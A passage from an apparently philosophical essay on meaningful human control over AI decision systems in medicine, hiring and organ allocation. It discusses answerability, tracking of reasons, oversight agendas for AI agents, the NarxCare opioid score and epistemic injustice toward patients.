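In the last version, Herbert and the system disagree. The system places April in its top ten but not its top three. Herbert has already read the ten applications and put her in his own top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. Herbert cannot tell whether the system marked her down because of a fault or bias, or because it detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would make those strengths a reason not to hire her. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary and that he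 would not be directly responsible for it.

They see a dilemma for any system that gives no explanations: it is pointless when it agrees with the person, and when it disagrees and the person's own reasons are inconclusive, it undermines the responsibility the person was there to bear.

But agreement does make a difference. It can rightly make a person more confident, as a second opinion often does, but it can also mislead. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on clinicians who accept a system's agreement uncritically. The resulting errors affected an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were.

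Herbert may also have options when he disagrees with the system. Baum, Mantel and colleagues concede that he could sometimes compare his track record with the system's, though the two may be equally good, and it is hard to establish whether a company really hired the best applicant. Outcomes are easier to check in a hospital, which can count clots. Herbert could also interview April again or ask a colleague. If he simply picks without doing any of this, he has no more excuse than Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser.

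Kozlovski adds a formal complaint by April and a panel that finds Herbert responsible for discrimination, and asks whether that means he is accountable for the decision, answerable for it, or the person to whom it is attributable. All three are possible if Herbert made the decision himself. Kozlovski argues that none of these holds once Herbert has relied on the opaque, biased system:

- **Accountability:** Herbert does not deserve blame for the discrimination, because he could not have known about it.
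- **Attributability:** The rejection does not reflect his values, so it would be unfair to call him a racist because of it.
- **Answerability:** He can explain why he followed the system but not why it gave that advice, so he is little more than its messenger.

The first two verdicts seem right. The third assumes that people are answerable only if they have a good answer.

### Whether answering for a decision takes understanding

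Baum, Kiener and colleagues treat answerability as a relation between people, in which certain others have the power to oblige a person to respond. Those others keep this power even if the person cannot work out which factors the software used. April can therefore ask Herbert why he rejected her, and he must respond. He may justify the decision, offer an excuse, deny that he caused the harm, show that it fell outside his role, or apologise. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* likewise stresses the people to whom someone must answer. For an automated flight, these are the passengers first, but also their families and the crew.

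The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people are not answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum, Kiener and colleagues adopt Kiener's earlier reply that a person who lacked this opportunity when acting may still have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. Herbert's job includes guarding against discrimination, so on this view he seems answerable even though he could not have foreseen this instance. The researchers call this strict answerability because it does not depend on fault. Being answerable is also different from being to blame. If Herbert had good reason to trust the accreditation, he can say so, and that may excuse him.

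Premise 4 is therefore false as stated, since someone can owe an answer without being able to give the reasons. A weaker and more plausible version is that people who will have to answer for a decision should be in a position to answer well, and that those who give them the job should make this possible. How much they must understand to do so is a separate question.

A person can understand the reasons for a decision without knowing how each fact behind it was established. A doctor may use a blood test without knowing the chemistry, or a radiologist's report without being able to read the scan. The doctor can still explain that the scan showed a clot, that the patient has never had a serious bleed, and that he fears another clot more than he fears bleeding. It need not be inconsistent to expect the same kind of explanation when some of the facts come from software.

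Omeljančiuk and colleagues make a similar distinction, using three questions from the medical ethicist Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Tests and software can help with the first two. They argue that the third requires a clinician who can relate the evidence to the patient's values and circumstances.

Medical teams have long shared responsibility, but each member can in principle explain their contribution, and the others can question it. With opaque software, there may be nobody who can reconstruct what settled the recommendation. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* notes that even developers often do not fully understand such diagnostic systems. This difference between software and colleagues is real but only one of degree, because an experienced nurse may rightly sense that a patient is getting worse and be unable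 to say what she noticed. Software can also be partly transparent. Perhaps nobody can say why the program put this patient's risk at 20%, but if its designers kept how it weighs harms separate from how it estimates risk, somebody can say that it treats a bleed as twice as bad as a clot.

Santoni de Sio calls explainability neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps, in a passage that Kozlovski quotes from *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024). Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had earlier criticised "solutionism", the belief that new technical or legal tools will solve the problem by themselves, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

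There is good evidence that explanations are not sufficient. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports earlier findings that explanations can make people more confident in a system's output without making their judgements more accurate. They help mainly when they let people check whether the output is correct. That may be why they helped the students in the wolf and husky experiment, who could see the snow for themselves. An explanation may also be false. Kozlovski points out that a second model built to interpret an opaque one may produce a plausible story instead of the real basis for the output. And if thousands of variables each contributed a little, an explanation that names only two or three of them may mislead even if everything in it is true.

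Whether a person needs an explanation depends on what it explains. A hospital can establish by testing that a program's output depends on whether patients can walk, even if nobody understands how the program works. But a doctor who does not know the reasons for prescribing a drug probably could not tell a patient why he should take it.

### Four combinations

There are four possible cases, since the system may or may not track the reasons and the doctor may or may not grasp them. In the easiest case, a nurse has recorded that the pneumonia patient thinks a bleed is three times as bad as a clot. The system takes this into account and advises against the anticoagulant, and the doctor can tell the patient why.

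In the second case, the arrangement works just as well, but the doctor does not understand it. The program lowers the dose because of the patient's kidneys, the pharmacist removes an interacting drug, and the doctor signs the result knowing only that the system is usually right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count this as control, provided that someone, perhaps the head pharmacist, meets the tracing condition. Omeljančiuk and colleagues could not count it as control, because the doctor has approved a treatment without judging whether it suits the patient.

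The reverse case, in which a person grasps a reason that the system as a whole fails to track, is rarer than it looks. Suppose a doctor knows about last year's stomach bleed and sees that the program has missed it. If she cancels the order, the system, which includes her, has responded to the bleed. It fails to do so only if she neglects to act or something stops her, such as ordering software that releases the first dose before anyone can cancel it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow the term "responsibility choreography" for situations in which clinicians remain fully accountable but have lost the power to decide.

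Nobody has control in the last case, where the doctor of the man on ward 7 wrongly assumes that the program's data include his ability to walk.

| | Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | A clinician who judges the case (Omeljančiuk and colleagues) | Acceptable risk (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tracks, doctor grasps | Control | Control | No control gap |
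| System tracks, doctor does not grasp | Control, if someone meets the tracing condition | No control | No control gap, if the risk is acceptable |
| System does not track, doctor grasps | No control | No control | Control gap, if the risk is unacceptable |
| System does not track, doctor does not grasp | No control | No control | Control gap, if the risk is unacceptable |

The views differ on the doctor who signs a good order without understanding it. If the patient asks why his dose is lower, she can call the pharmacist, which seems good enough for a technical adjustment. It seems much less adequate if what she cannot explain is a choice to accept a higher risk of bleeding on his behalf. He could have objected to that choice only if someone had told him about it. The case for requiring the doctor herself to understand the reasons is therefore strongest when a decision depends on how the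 patient weighs the outcomes.

### Setting the terms in advance

In all these cases a person checks one output at a time, which becomes impractical as software handles more cases or takes more steps on its own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues write about AI agents, which act without asking permission at each step. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent manage her correspondence, at dozens of items an hour. The agent has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full. But over a week it turns away students more than anyone else, because they tend to ask at short notice. She could not see this pattern in any single refusal, and approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

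The researchers propose that she set out a "normative agenda" beforehand, a documented statement of the terms on which the agent acts. It has four kinds of content, which can be adapted to the clot program:

- **Purposes:** prevent clots without causing bleeds that the patient would consider worse.
- **Limits on what the software may do:** prepare orders, but never for a patient who has had a serious bleed in the past year.
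- **Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle:** the patient's own view of bleeding, or plans for surgery.
- **Conditions for handing the case to a person:** missing records, or an unusual combination of illnesses.

People then inspect what the software has done across many cases and revise the agenda. Suppose the program uses a standard weighing whenever nobody has recorded the patient's view. An inspection might show that this happens mostly to patients who need an interpreter, even though each prescription may have looked reasonable to the doctor who signed it.

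Under this arrangement, those who write the agenda must understand the general reasons, such as why a bleed should count for more than a clot and for which patients it should not. Inspectors must be able to compare what the software did with those reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out that a million justifications in a form no human can read would not help them. The doctor must understand the cases the program hands over and know the agenda well enough to notice a patient it does not fit.

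Responsibility is divided in a similar way. The person who set the agenda is at fault if it left out something it should have covered, or if nobody inspected the results. If the agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the provider is responsible. Both may be fully responsible for the same harm.

An agenda cannot replace judgement at the bedside, because the same fact can count differently in different cases. A patient's calm about the risk of bleeding normally favours the drug, but not if he is calm only because nobody has told him what a bleed could do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues accept that no set of rules can anticipate every such exception, which is one reason they want people to keep revising the agenda. They also warn that writing agendas and keeping logs can become a formality that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. If the available technology does not let people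 state, inspect and revise the terms properly, they think deployment should wait.

The proposal assumes that a single person sets the terms, and the researchers say it would need further work to cover oversight shared by several people or held by an institution. In a hospital, the vendor may choose the cut-off for "high risk", a committee may decide how to weigh bleeds against clots, and the doctor may enter what the patient says he wants. Each may understand their own part of the agenda without anyone having considered whether the parts fit together.

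## Whose reasons the system should answer to

Six parties have some say in whether the pneumonia patient gets an anticoagulant, and each can have good reasons and bad ones. The patient fears a bleed because of how his brother died, but he might also refuse because he wrongly believes people can never stop taking the drug. The doctor knows he may need an operation on Thursday, but she may also think a clot is more likely than a bleed to get her sued. The program's designers may have had good evidence for treating a bleed as twice as bad as a clot, but they also had a product to sell. A hospital protocol protects patients from forgetful doctors, though the managers may also want better clot figures to publish. An insurer can point out that money spent on one patient is not available for another, but it also profits when it refuses a claim. Legislators require doctors to obtain consent, but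 they sometimes pass laws mainly to look tough.

We therefore need to know whose reasons count, which of their reasons count, and for which part of the decision. An insurer has some claim to a say in whether an expensive new drug is worth paying for, but no claim to decide how much this man minds a bleed.

### The case for counting patients

Writers on health have mostly put clinicians in control. The review by Hille and colleagues found that publications named clinicians as controllers far more often than patients, and named designers as controllers only 4 times. Designers were named 19 times as people who make control possible, ahead of legislative authorities (6) and researchers (4). The usual view is thus that designers build a controllable system and clinicians control it. These counts reflect which groups writers thought of more than which groups they had argued for, since 28 of the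 42 publications gave the subject only one or two paragraphs. The review covers no publications after September 2021.

Hille and colleagues think this focus on designers and clinicians is too narrow. The patient's health is at stake, and patients may rule out a treatment because of their values. One idea they found in the literature was to make patients co-managers of their own data. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on Kant to argue that patients should be "fellow workers" who help interpret what the software produces.

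A patient who only supplies preferences can tell the doctor that a bleed is three times as bad as a clot, but one who helps to interpret the estimate might also ask whether 20% assumes that he stays in bed all day, because he doesn't. The program overestimated the risk for the man on ward 7 because his neighbours were bedridden, and he could have exposed the mistake by asking that question.

Some patients are too ill to take part in the decision, and others would rather leave it to the doctor. A patient's say also extends only to what happens to his own body, not to whether he or someone else gets the last bed in intensive care. Still, it is hard to see how a system could respond to the relevant reasons in medicine if it could not respond to the patient's.

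### Counting only good reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, would use the distinction between normative and motivating reasons to exclude all the bad ones. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, while a motivating reason is what moves someone to act. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

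Veluwenkamp argues that earlier writers on tracking often departed from the theory of responsibility it comes from by treating any intention or plan that explains behaviour as a reason. A drug addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she craves it and believes it will satisfy the craving. She lacks control because she cannot act on her normative reasons, which are the good reasons to stop. If losing control means no longer responding to normative reasons, then a system under control must respond to them too.

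Suppose the doctor orders a full dose because she believes the pneumonia patient's kidneys work normally, but this morning's blood test shows that they don't. Software that tracked her motivating reasons would send the order, but it would clearly be better to query it, as software that tracked normative reasons would. The restriction to normative reasons also settles the case of the commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon fails the tracking condition because it serves his motives but does not respond to the reasons for sparing civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, counted this case as meaningful human control.

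Kozlovski objects with the example of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A car could sensibly refuse, though, if its owner told it to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. Medicine has many cases like the gambler's. If the pneumonia patient refuses the anticoagulant because he thinks he could never stop taking it, the doctor should correct him. If he understands the correction and still refuses, she may not override his refusal just because his reasons are poor.

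Veluwenkamp's defenders can reasonably reply that the refusal is itself a normative reason. The man is entitled to decide what goes into his body, whatever his motives, and the gambler is perhaps entitled to decide where he travels. But the proposal then settles much less, because hardly anyone wants software to respond to bad reasons, and people mostly disagree about which reasons are good. The restriction still rules out the doctor's fear of a lawsuit and the managers' wish for better figures. It also means that if the reasons that count are facts about the case, such as an earlier bleed, we need to ask who can know those facts as well as whose wishes should prevail.

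### Fixing the scope in advance

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed the moral operational design domain as a limit on where a system should operate, but it can also limit the reasons the system considers. Kozlovski describes how this might work for a car. The designers could forbid the car to drive onto lawns except in an emergency, which would protect the flower bed. They could also specify that it should not evaluate the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination, so it would still take the gambler where he wants to go.

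A hospital could specify that a competent patient's refusal stops the clot program's order, and that the software must not assess his reasons. That seems better than asking software to judge whether his reasons are good enough. The hospital could also bar the program from considering the patient's criminal record or the price of his bed.

A fixed scope leaves out any reason that nobody thought to include. Suppose a committee lists clots, bleeds, kidney function, planned operations and refusals, and the program then recommends heparin, a common anticoagulant made from pig intestines. A Muslim or vegetarian patient may well prefer a synthetic alternative, but the form has no place to record this, and the patient doesn't object because nobody has told him where the drug comes from.

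Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, trace this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a machine can tell what is relevant to an action. In an example they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that first works out the consequences of its actions. This robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on another irrelevant proof. The committee has a similar problem, because its list cannot cover everything, however long it is.

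Asking more people helps, but a design team learns only what the people it invited think is relevant. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), for example, reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles, from which the researchers identified thirteen categories of reasons and linked them to the roles of the people involved. Such interviews are a sensible way to start a list, but a hospital that asked only experts on the clot program might easily have missed the problem with heparin.

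Kuilman and colleagues therefore want people to be able to contest a system's outputs throughout its life, and want designers to respond by changing the system, such as its data, its goal or the patterns it picks up. In the heparin case, one complaint could lead designers to add a question to the admission form. That would help later patients more than the one who complained, and it would happen only if patients found out they had something to complain about.

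### Ranking near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, rank reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. A driver turns right because she intends to leave the motorway, but also because she wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The intention to turn is a proximal reason, her broader plans are more distal, and laws and social norms are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually more complex and further from the act in time.

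Each kind of reason also has typical holders. Drivers have the most proximal reasons, while governments express theirs in laws. A ranking of reasons is therefore also, roughly, a ranking of people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how designers could use it with a simple rule in two clauses:

1. Respond to a proximal reason unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that clause 1 allows.

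Lucy is driving home in thick fog. She dislikes technology and has chosen to steer the car herself. Then the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wreck she has not seen. Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely, and the car follows the plan.

John is passing the same wreck with the autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The steering wheel goes loose, the car pulls over, and a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and offer help. This time a legal duty to rescue has overridden both John's plan and his immediate intention.

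A situation like the one with Lucy's car could arise in a hospital. A tired doctor selects the standard dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. Her immediate intention conflicts with her own aim of preventing a clot without causing a bleed. The software stops the order, and she would presumably be grateful.

A patient in John's position is a much more troubling case. Suppose he refuses the anticoagulant, but a hospital protocol prescribes one for everybody whose risk of a clot is above 10%. The protocol is more distal than his refusal, so under clause 1 the refusal has to give way. The law on consent is more distal still, so it would protect his refusal, but a foolish law would be just as distal and would take the same priority. Distance from the act does not measure importance, since an insurer's annual spending target is much further from the bedside than a patient's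 pain.

Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful as long as it ranks normative reasons. That condition would exclude a spending target that serves no good purpose, but a reasonable target would still outrank the pain. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on the rule. They say it favours safety over individual freedom, that other rules could favour the driver, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. So the scale is a good way to describe a conflict between different people's reasons, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whose reasons should take priority.

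### NarxCare

NarxCare, software used by American doctors and pharmacists, raises these questions. It scores each patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse and displays the score alongside their other records. The doctor formally decides whether to prescribe. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) use NarxCare as their main case in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, drawing on the legal scholar Oliva and the journalist Szalavitz.

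The full list of factors behind the score is not public. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report, citing Oliva, that the factors include whether a patient has experienced sexual assault, has a criminal record, or has travelled a long way to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey may be a sign of "doctor shopping" (visiting several doctors to collect prescriptions), but people in rural areas often travel far because there is no doctor nearby. Without the full list, a patient cannot check what raised her score, and a doctor cannot tell how seriously to take it.

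Szalavitz described a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without letting her explain why she might need an opioid. It later turned out that her medical record included her pet's medication, which had gone into her score.

Cancer patients may also be at risk of a misleading flag, since they often see several specialists. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a finding by Delcher and colleagues that 20% of patients flagged for suspected doctor and pharmacy shopping had a cancer diagnosis. That figure is worrying, but it does not give NarxCare's error rate. The patients were flagged for a pattern of visits, which is not necessarily the same as a high overall score, and we would also need to know how many of the other 80% were misusing opioids. It would also help to know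 how common cancer is among opioid patients without a flag, because if that figure were also 20%, the flag would not be singling out people with cancer.

Doctors who distrust a score still have a strong motive to follow it, even though the software formally only supports their decision. According to Oliva, doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and may even lose their licence. Buonora and colleagues, who are clinicians, worried in 2024 that fear of criminal liability could compromise their care of patients. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that this is odd, because liability is supposed to make professionals take responsibility for their decisions, but here the safe course is to defer to the score.

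NarxCare is a hard test for the two-clause rule because the result depends on how we describe the state's reason, and the ranking doesn't determine which description to use. If the state's reason is that doctors should write fewer opioid prescriptions, it is more distal than a doctor's intention to relieve one woman's pain, so the rule favours sending her home. If the state's reason is to prevent addiction, it gives no ground for refusing her because of medicine that her pet took, and the system failed to respond to both the legislators' reasons and the woman's.

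Veluwenkamp's restriction gives the right result, because the pet's medicine was no reason to refuse her. But someone had to find out that the medicine was for the pet. A fixed scope might have excluded criminal records and journeys from the score, but few committees would have thought to exclude pets' medicine. Each proposal needs a way to bring the patient's knowledge into the decision.

### How patients' reasons go missing

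Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that control failed at this point. A system can respond to the relevant reasons only if they reach it, and some of them have to come from patients. Epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, often keeps those reasons out. In one form, a listener gives people less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice, as when a doctor dismisses a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In another, people cannot explain their experience to others because society lacks a concept for it, as with postpartum depression before medicine recognised it.

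Three mechanisms do the damage, in their account:

- **Objectification:** Staff treat the patient as a source of data and not as someone who can tell them things. They read her scans and her score but do not ask her.
- **Capacity:** After repeated dismissals, the patient loses confidence in what she knows, and eventually the ability to explain it.
- **Self-silencing:** The patient could explain but chooses not to, because she expects the doctor to find her account irrelevant or unintelligible.

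The evidence for objectification is fairly good. It includes the case of the woman with endometriosis and interviews by Leichtling and colleagues (2017), which Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite. In those interviews, clinicians said that when a new patient had a worrying prescription-monitoring profile, they declined to prescribe except for acute conditions they could verify. Hildebran and colleagues found that clinicians often closed off communication after seeing a worrying record, or did not tell the patient about it. These findings show how doctors react to a suspicious record, but they may not show what a numerical score adds, since Leichtling's clinicians were talking about profiles.

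The other two mechanisms rest on weaker evidence, at least for NarxCare. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio support them with philosophical work on how people internalise low expectations and hold back what they know, and suggest that the same could happen here. They write that it is "not too far-fetched to assume" that patients would censor themselves when a score seems to have the power to decide. That is plausible, but establishing how often it happens would take interviews with patients. This matters because the mechanisms call for different remedies. A doctor can correct objectification by asking the patient a question. But a patient who has already decided that answering is pointless will give a short answer, and the doctor may conclude that the patient had nothing more to say.

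Doctors can also lose their say in treatment. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare doctors in this position to workers whose managers control them through technology, as factory managers did with the assembly line. If a doctor knows that a patient's pain is real but prescribes nothing because of the score, the doctor's expertise makes no difference to the treatment.

### Is this more than bad data?

A sceptic could say that all these problems are technical, and that the score would treat people properly if the record left out the pet's medicine and included the cancer diagnosis, and if the score allowed for rural distances. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that bias is part of the problem. They compare NarxCare to an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used patients' past healthcare costs to decide who should get extra help. It disadvantaged Black patients, who had had less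 access to care.

They give two reasons why better data would not be enough. The first is that some relevant facts, such as how a patient lives with her pain, can only come from the patient. This depends on the task, and they accept that a patient's account may matter much less in radiology, where the software reads an image. The second is that the legal pressure on doctors would remain even if the score improved.

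The pet's medicine was bad data that caused the high score, and a cleaner record would have prevented the problem. But the error went uncorrected because no one asked the woman, who could probably have cleared it up in a minute. The next patient's record will contain a different mistake, and she too may be the only person in the room who can spot it. Listening to patients is therefore partly a way to catch bad data, so the sceptic has a reason to want it too.

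Not every such failure may be an injustice. Fricker's central cases involve prejudice, and a doctor who trusts a patient less because of relevant evidence need not be prejudiced. People who want opioids to misuse or sell have a motive to lie about pain, which nobody else can feel. If a score were accurate, a doctor who weighed it against the patient's account could reasonably give that account less weight. The injustice begins when the doctor gives the score more weight than its accuracy warrants, or refuses to listen to the patient at all.

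Injustice and a failure of tracking can also occur without each other. A rushed doctor may miss a patient's reason without thinking any less of the patient. Another doctor may dismiss what a patient says out of prejudice and still treat her correctly, because the same facts are in her record. The doctor has wronged her, but the system has still responded to the facts. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio sometimes say that control requires epistemic justice and sometimes call epistemic justice an "important enabler" of control, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

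### The case for a score

There are good reasons to give doctors a tool like NarxCare. A doctor who sees a patient for ten minutes does not know what three other doctors prescribed last month, and overlapping opioid prescriptions can kill. Software can summarise that history in seconds. It may also be fairer, since a doctor without a score has to rely on impressions, which can be distorted by prejudice about women, poor people or ethnic minorities.

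This is a good argument for showing doctors a patient's prescription history, and perhaps a warning, but a much weaker one for making the warning hard to override. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for an opioid and 20 of them would misuse it. A fairly good score flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. A doctor who refused all 65 flagged patients would deny the drug to 49 people who would not have misused it, about three in four of those flagged. These numbers are invented, but wrong flags often outnumber correct ones when the behaviour is rare. A flag like this is a good reason for the doctor to ask the patient some questions before deciding whether to prescribe.

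Whether a real score does more good than harm depends on what happens to patients afterwards. Oliva objects that people judge such systems a success when prescriptions fall, even if patients who lose their medication develop serious mental illness, kill themselves or turn to illegal drugs. A fair assessment would weigh those harms against the addictions and overdoses that the score prevents. It would also count untreated pain, which is poorly recorded in prescription databases.

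Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want patients and clinicians to have real power over how such systems are designed and introduced. They think consultation alone is not enough, because designers tend to fit what people tell them into their own view of the problem. A panel of rural patients might well have objected to counting long journeys in the score, but it could not have helped the woman with endometriosis on the day the hospital sent her home. She needed to see what had raised her score and talk to somebody who could correct it, and her doctor needed to be able to prescribe without risking a licence.

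A hospital could check whether its system tracks patients' reasons by reviewing past cases in which a patient with a high score gave a truthful explanation, and counting how often the explanation changed the decision. If it never did, the system was not tracking those reasons, even if staff listened politely.

Better listening would not settle every case. Suppose a woman in severe pain really was addicted to opioids ten years ago. Her score is accurate, she has told her doctor everything, and nobody doubts her. She, her doctor and the legislators who wrote the prescribing rules could still disagree about whether she should be given opioids.

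## When the reasons do not settle the answer

The people deciding about the woman who was once addicted to opioids may still disagree after everyone has listened to her. Writers often call such cases "contested", a word that covers four different problems, each of which needs a different remedy.

People may not know enough facts. For example, perhaps nobody knows how likely a five-day course of opioids is to restart an addiction that ended ten years ago. A good study could help.

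The woman and the legislators who wrote the prescribing rules may also agree on the facts and disagree about values. Suppose both accept that the risk of a relapse is 5%. The woman thinks five days without severe pain are worth that risk, and the legislators do not. More data will not help, because they already agree about the risk. They need a fair way of deciding whose view prevails.

A person can be undecided even when nobody disagrees with her. The doctor may be unsure whether relieving severe pain matters more than avoiding a 5% risk of relapse. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. If there is an answer she has not found, she might find it by thinking longer or asking a colleague.

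Finally, even when the doctor knows every relevant fact and is clear about what matters, prescribing may be neither better than refusing, nor worse, nor equally good. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination.

These problems are easy to confuse in practice. If an ethics committee splits four to three, the members may have read the evidence differently, held different values, all been unsure, or faced options that no argument could rank.

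### Neither better nor equal

It may seem that if neither of two options is better, they must be equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz denied this. In his example, someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and can never switch. Suppose neither career is better. Raz thought that nobody could seriously claim they have exactly the same value, and he called such options incommensurate. The small-improvement argument supports him:

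1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. If the careers were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice.
3. Adding £100 a year to the lawyer's salary would not make law the better choice.
4. So the careers are not exactly equal.

In a real tie, by contrast, a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If two identical flats have the same rent, for example, a discount of £1 a month on one is enough reason to choose it.

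Lacking a common unit is not enough to make options incommensurate. Kozlovski points out that justice has no unit, yet an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Critics can challenge the first step of the argument by suggesting that one career may be better for this person, but she cannot tell which. An extra £100 would not settle the choice in that case either, because it is too small to outweigh her uncertainty. That may well be true of careers, since nobody knows how twenty years in an orchestra will turn out. The objection is less convincing for a choice between coffee and tea, an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone who has just tasted both knows how they taste. She may find neither better, and a slightly improved coffee may not change that.

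Others think the word "better" is too vague to give an answer. Suppose Alex has fewer hairs than Bobby, but they cover more of his head. Whether Alex is balder depends on whether we count hairs or measure bare skin. Similarly, people could define "a better career" more precisely in several acceptable ways, some of which would favour law and others the clarinet. Making the term precise, which philosophers call precisification, produces an answer, but the choice of definition is arbitrary.

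Chang instead proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A dull life with financial security and an exciting one without it can be on a par. We can compare them, but they are so different in kind that none of the usual three relations fits. Chang argues that a person can then commit to one option and, by doing so, give herself a reason to choose it. She sees such commitments as the way people shape their own lives.

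Whichever theory is right, a hospital's software should not present one of these options as definitely better. But the theories suggest different remedies. Anyone with the authority could choose a sharper definition, while only the person whose life it is can make Chang's kind of commitment.

### Does this defeat meaningful human control?

Raz believed that people usually have several reasonable options and nothing to show that one is best. Kozlovski argues that, if Raz is right, current ways of achieving both tracking and tracing face a problem. On Kozlovski's reading, tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, which it cannot do if the reasons favour no option. Counting only good reasons does not help, because the reasons for choosing law and for choosing the clarinet are all good. A fixed scope does not help either, because the reasons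 within it can still leave the choice open. Ranking reasons by their distance from the act would require giving each reason a value on a scale that may not exist.

Kozlovski illustrates this with a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages, and their commanding officer can negotiate with them or punish them more or less harshly. She has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give every aspect of the case a precise weight and calculate the ideal response. Several responses are defensible, and no calculation could show that one of them is best, even with more information or computing power.

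This is a good argument against software that calculates a single best punishment, but it does not refute the tracking condition, which applies to the officer as well as the software. An officer who pardons the soldiers can meet the condition if she would have punished them for killing a sergeant. The reasons rule out some responses and leave others open, and she can choose any of the open ones without ignoring a reason. Software could help by listing the defensible responses and leaving the choice to her.

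The objection to ranking reasons by distance is also too strong, because people can put things in order without a unit of measurement. But the ranking would not help the officer much, since deterrence and reconciliation are both distant aims.

Still, Kozlovski has found that the tracking condition is incomplete, because it does not determine who should choose when the reasons leave several options open. Suppose one army lets the officer choose among the defensible responses, and another has software pick one at random. Both arrangements respond to the reasons equally well, yet the officer has more control in the first army. Choices that are each defensible can also form an unjust pattern, for example if the software always chose the harshest defensible punishment for soldiers from one region.

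Kozlovski's argument about tracing starts with a meal-planning program that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, the program replies that it is not. Creaminess is just a good feature of bananas, and there are also good reasons to choose the pear. The user has learned why a banana is acceptable but not why the program recommended it over the pear. This gap hardly matters for dessert, but it would matter if a program gave an organ to one patient instead of another and a doctor had to answer for the decision. Kozlovski argues that the doctor could not do so by citing the first patient's age or number of children if other facts favoured the second. The doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in.

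People who choose between incommensurate options cannot fully explain their choices either. The clarinettist can tell you what she loves about music, but she cannot show that music was better than law. We still think she can answer for her choice. Similarly, the doctor could tell the second patient that both patients had strong claims, that the medical reasons did not favour either, and that the hospital settles such cases by a published rule. This answer would be honest, even if the patient hated it. It would be dishonest to say the program's pick showed that the first patient's claim was stronger.

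Kozlovski's worry about whose choice it is seems harder to answer. The clarinettist's choice expresses what she cares about, but a doctor who accepts a program's pick because either option would do may be expressing nobody's values. Kozlovski warns that people in this position may stop contesting recommendations. That would be a real loss to a patient choosing between a longer life in severe pain and a shorter one without it. It matters less in organ allocation, because few people want a surgeon's personal commitments to determine who lives. No one knows how often such cases arise in practice, and Kozlovski leaves that question to later research.

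### Two candidates for one organ

Suppose a program scores candidates for an organ from 0 to 1 on urgency and on expected benefit. Candidate A scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on benefit, while candidate B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the weight on urgency is *w* and the weight on benefit is 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- A: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
- B: 0.5*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

These are equal when *w* is 0.5. A gets the organ if the weight on urgency is any higher, and B gets it if the weight is any lower.

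| Weight on urgency | A's total | B's total | Who gets the organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | B |
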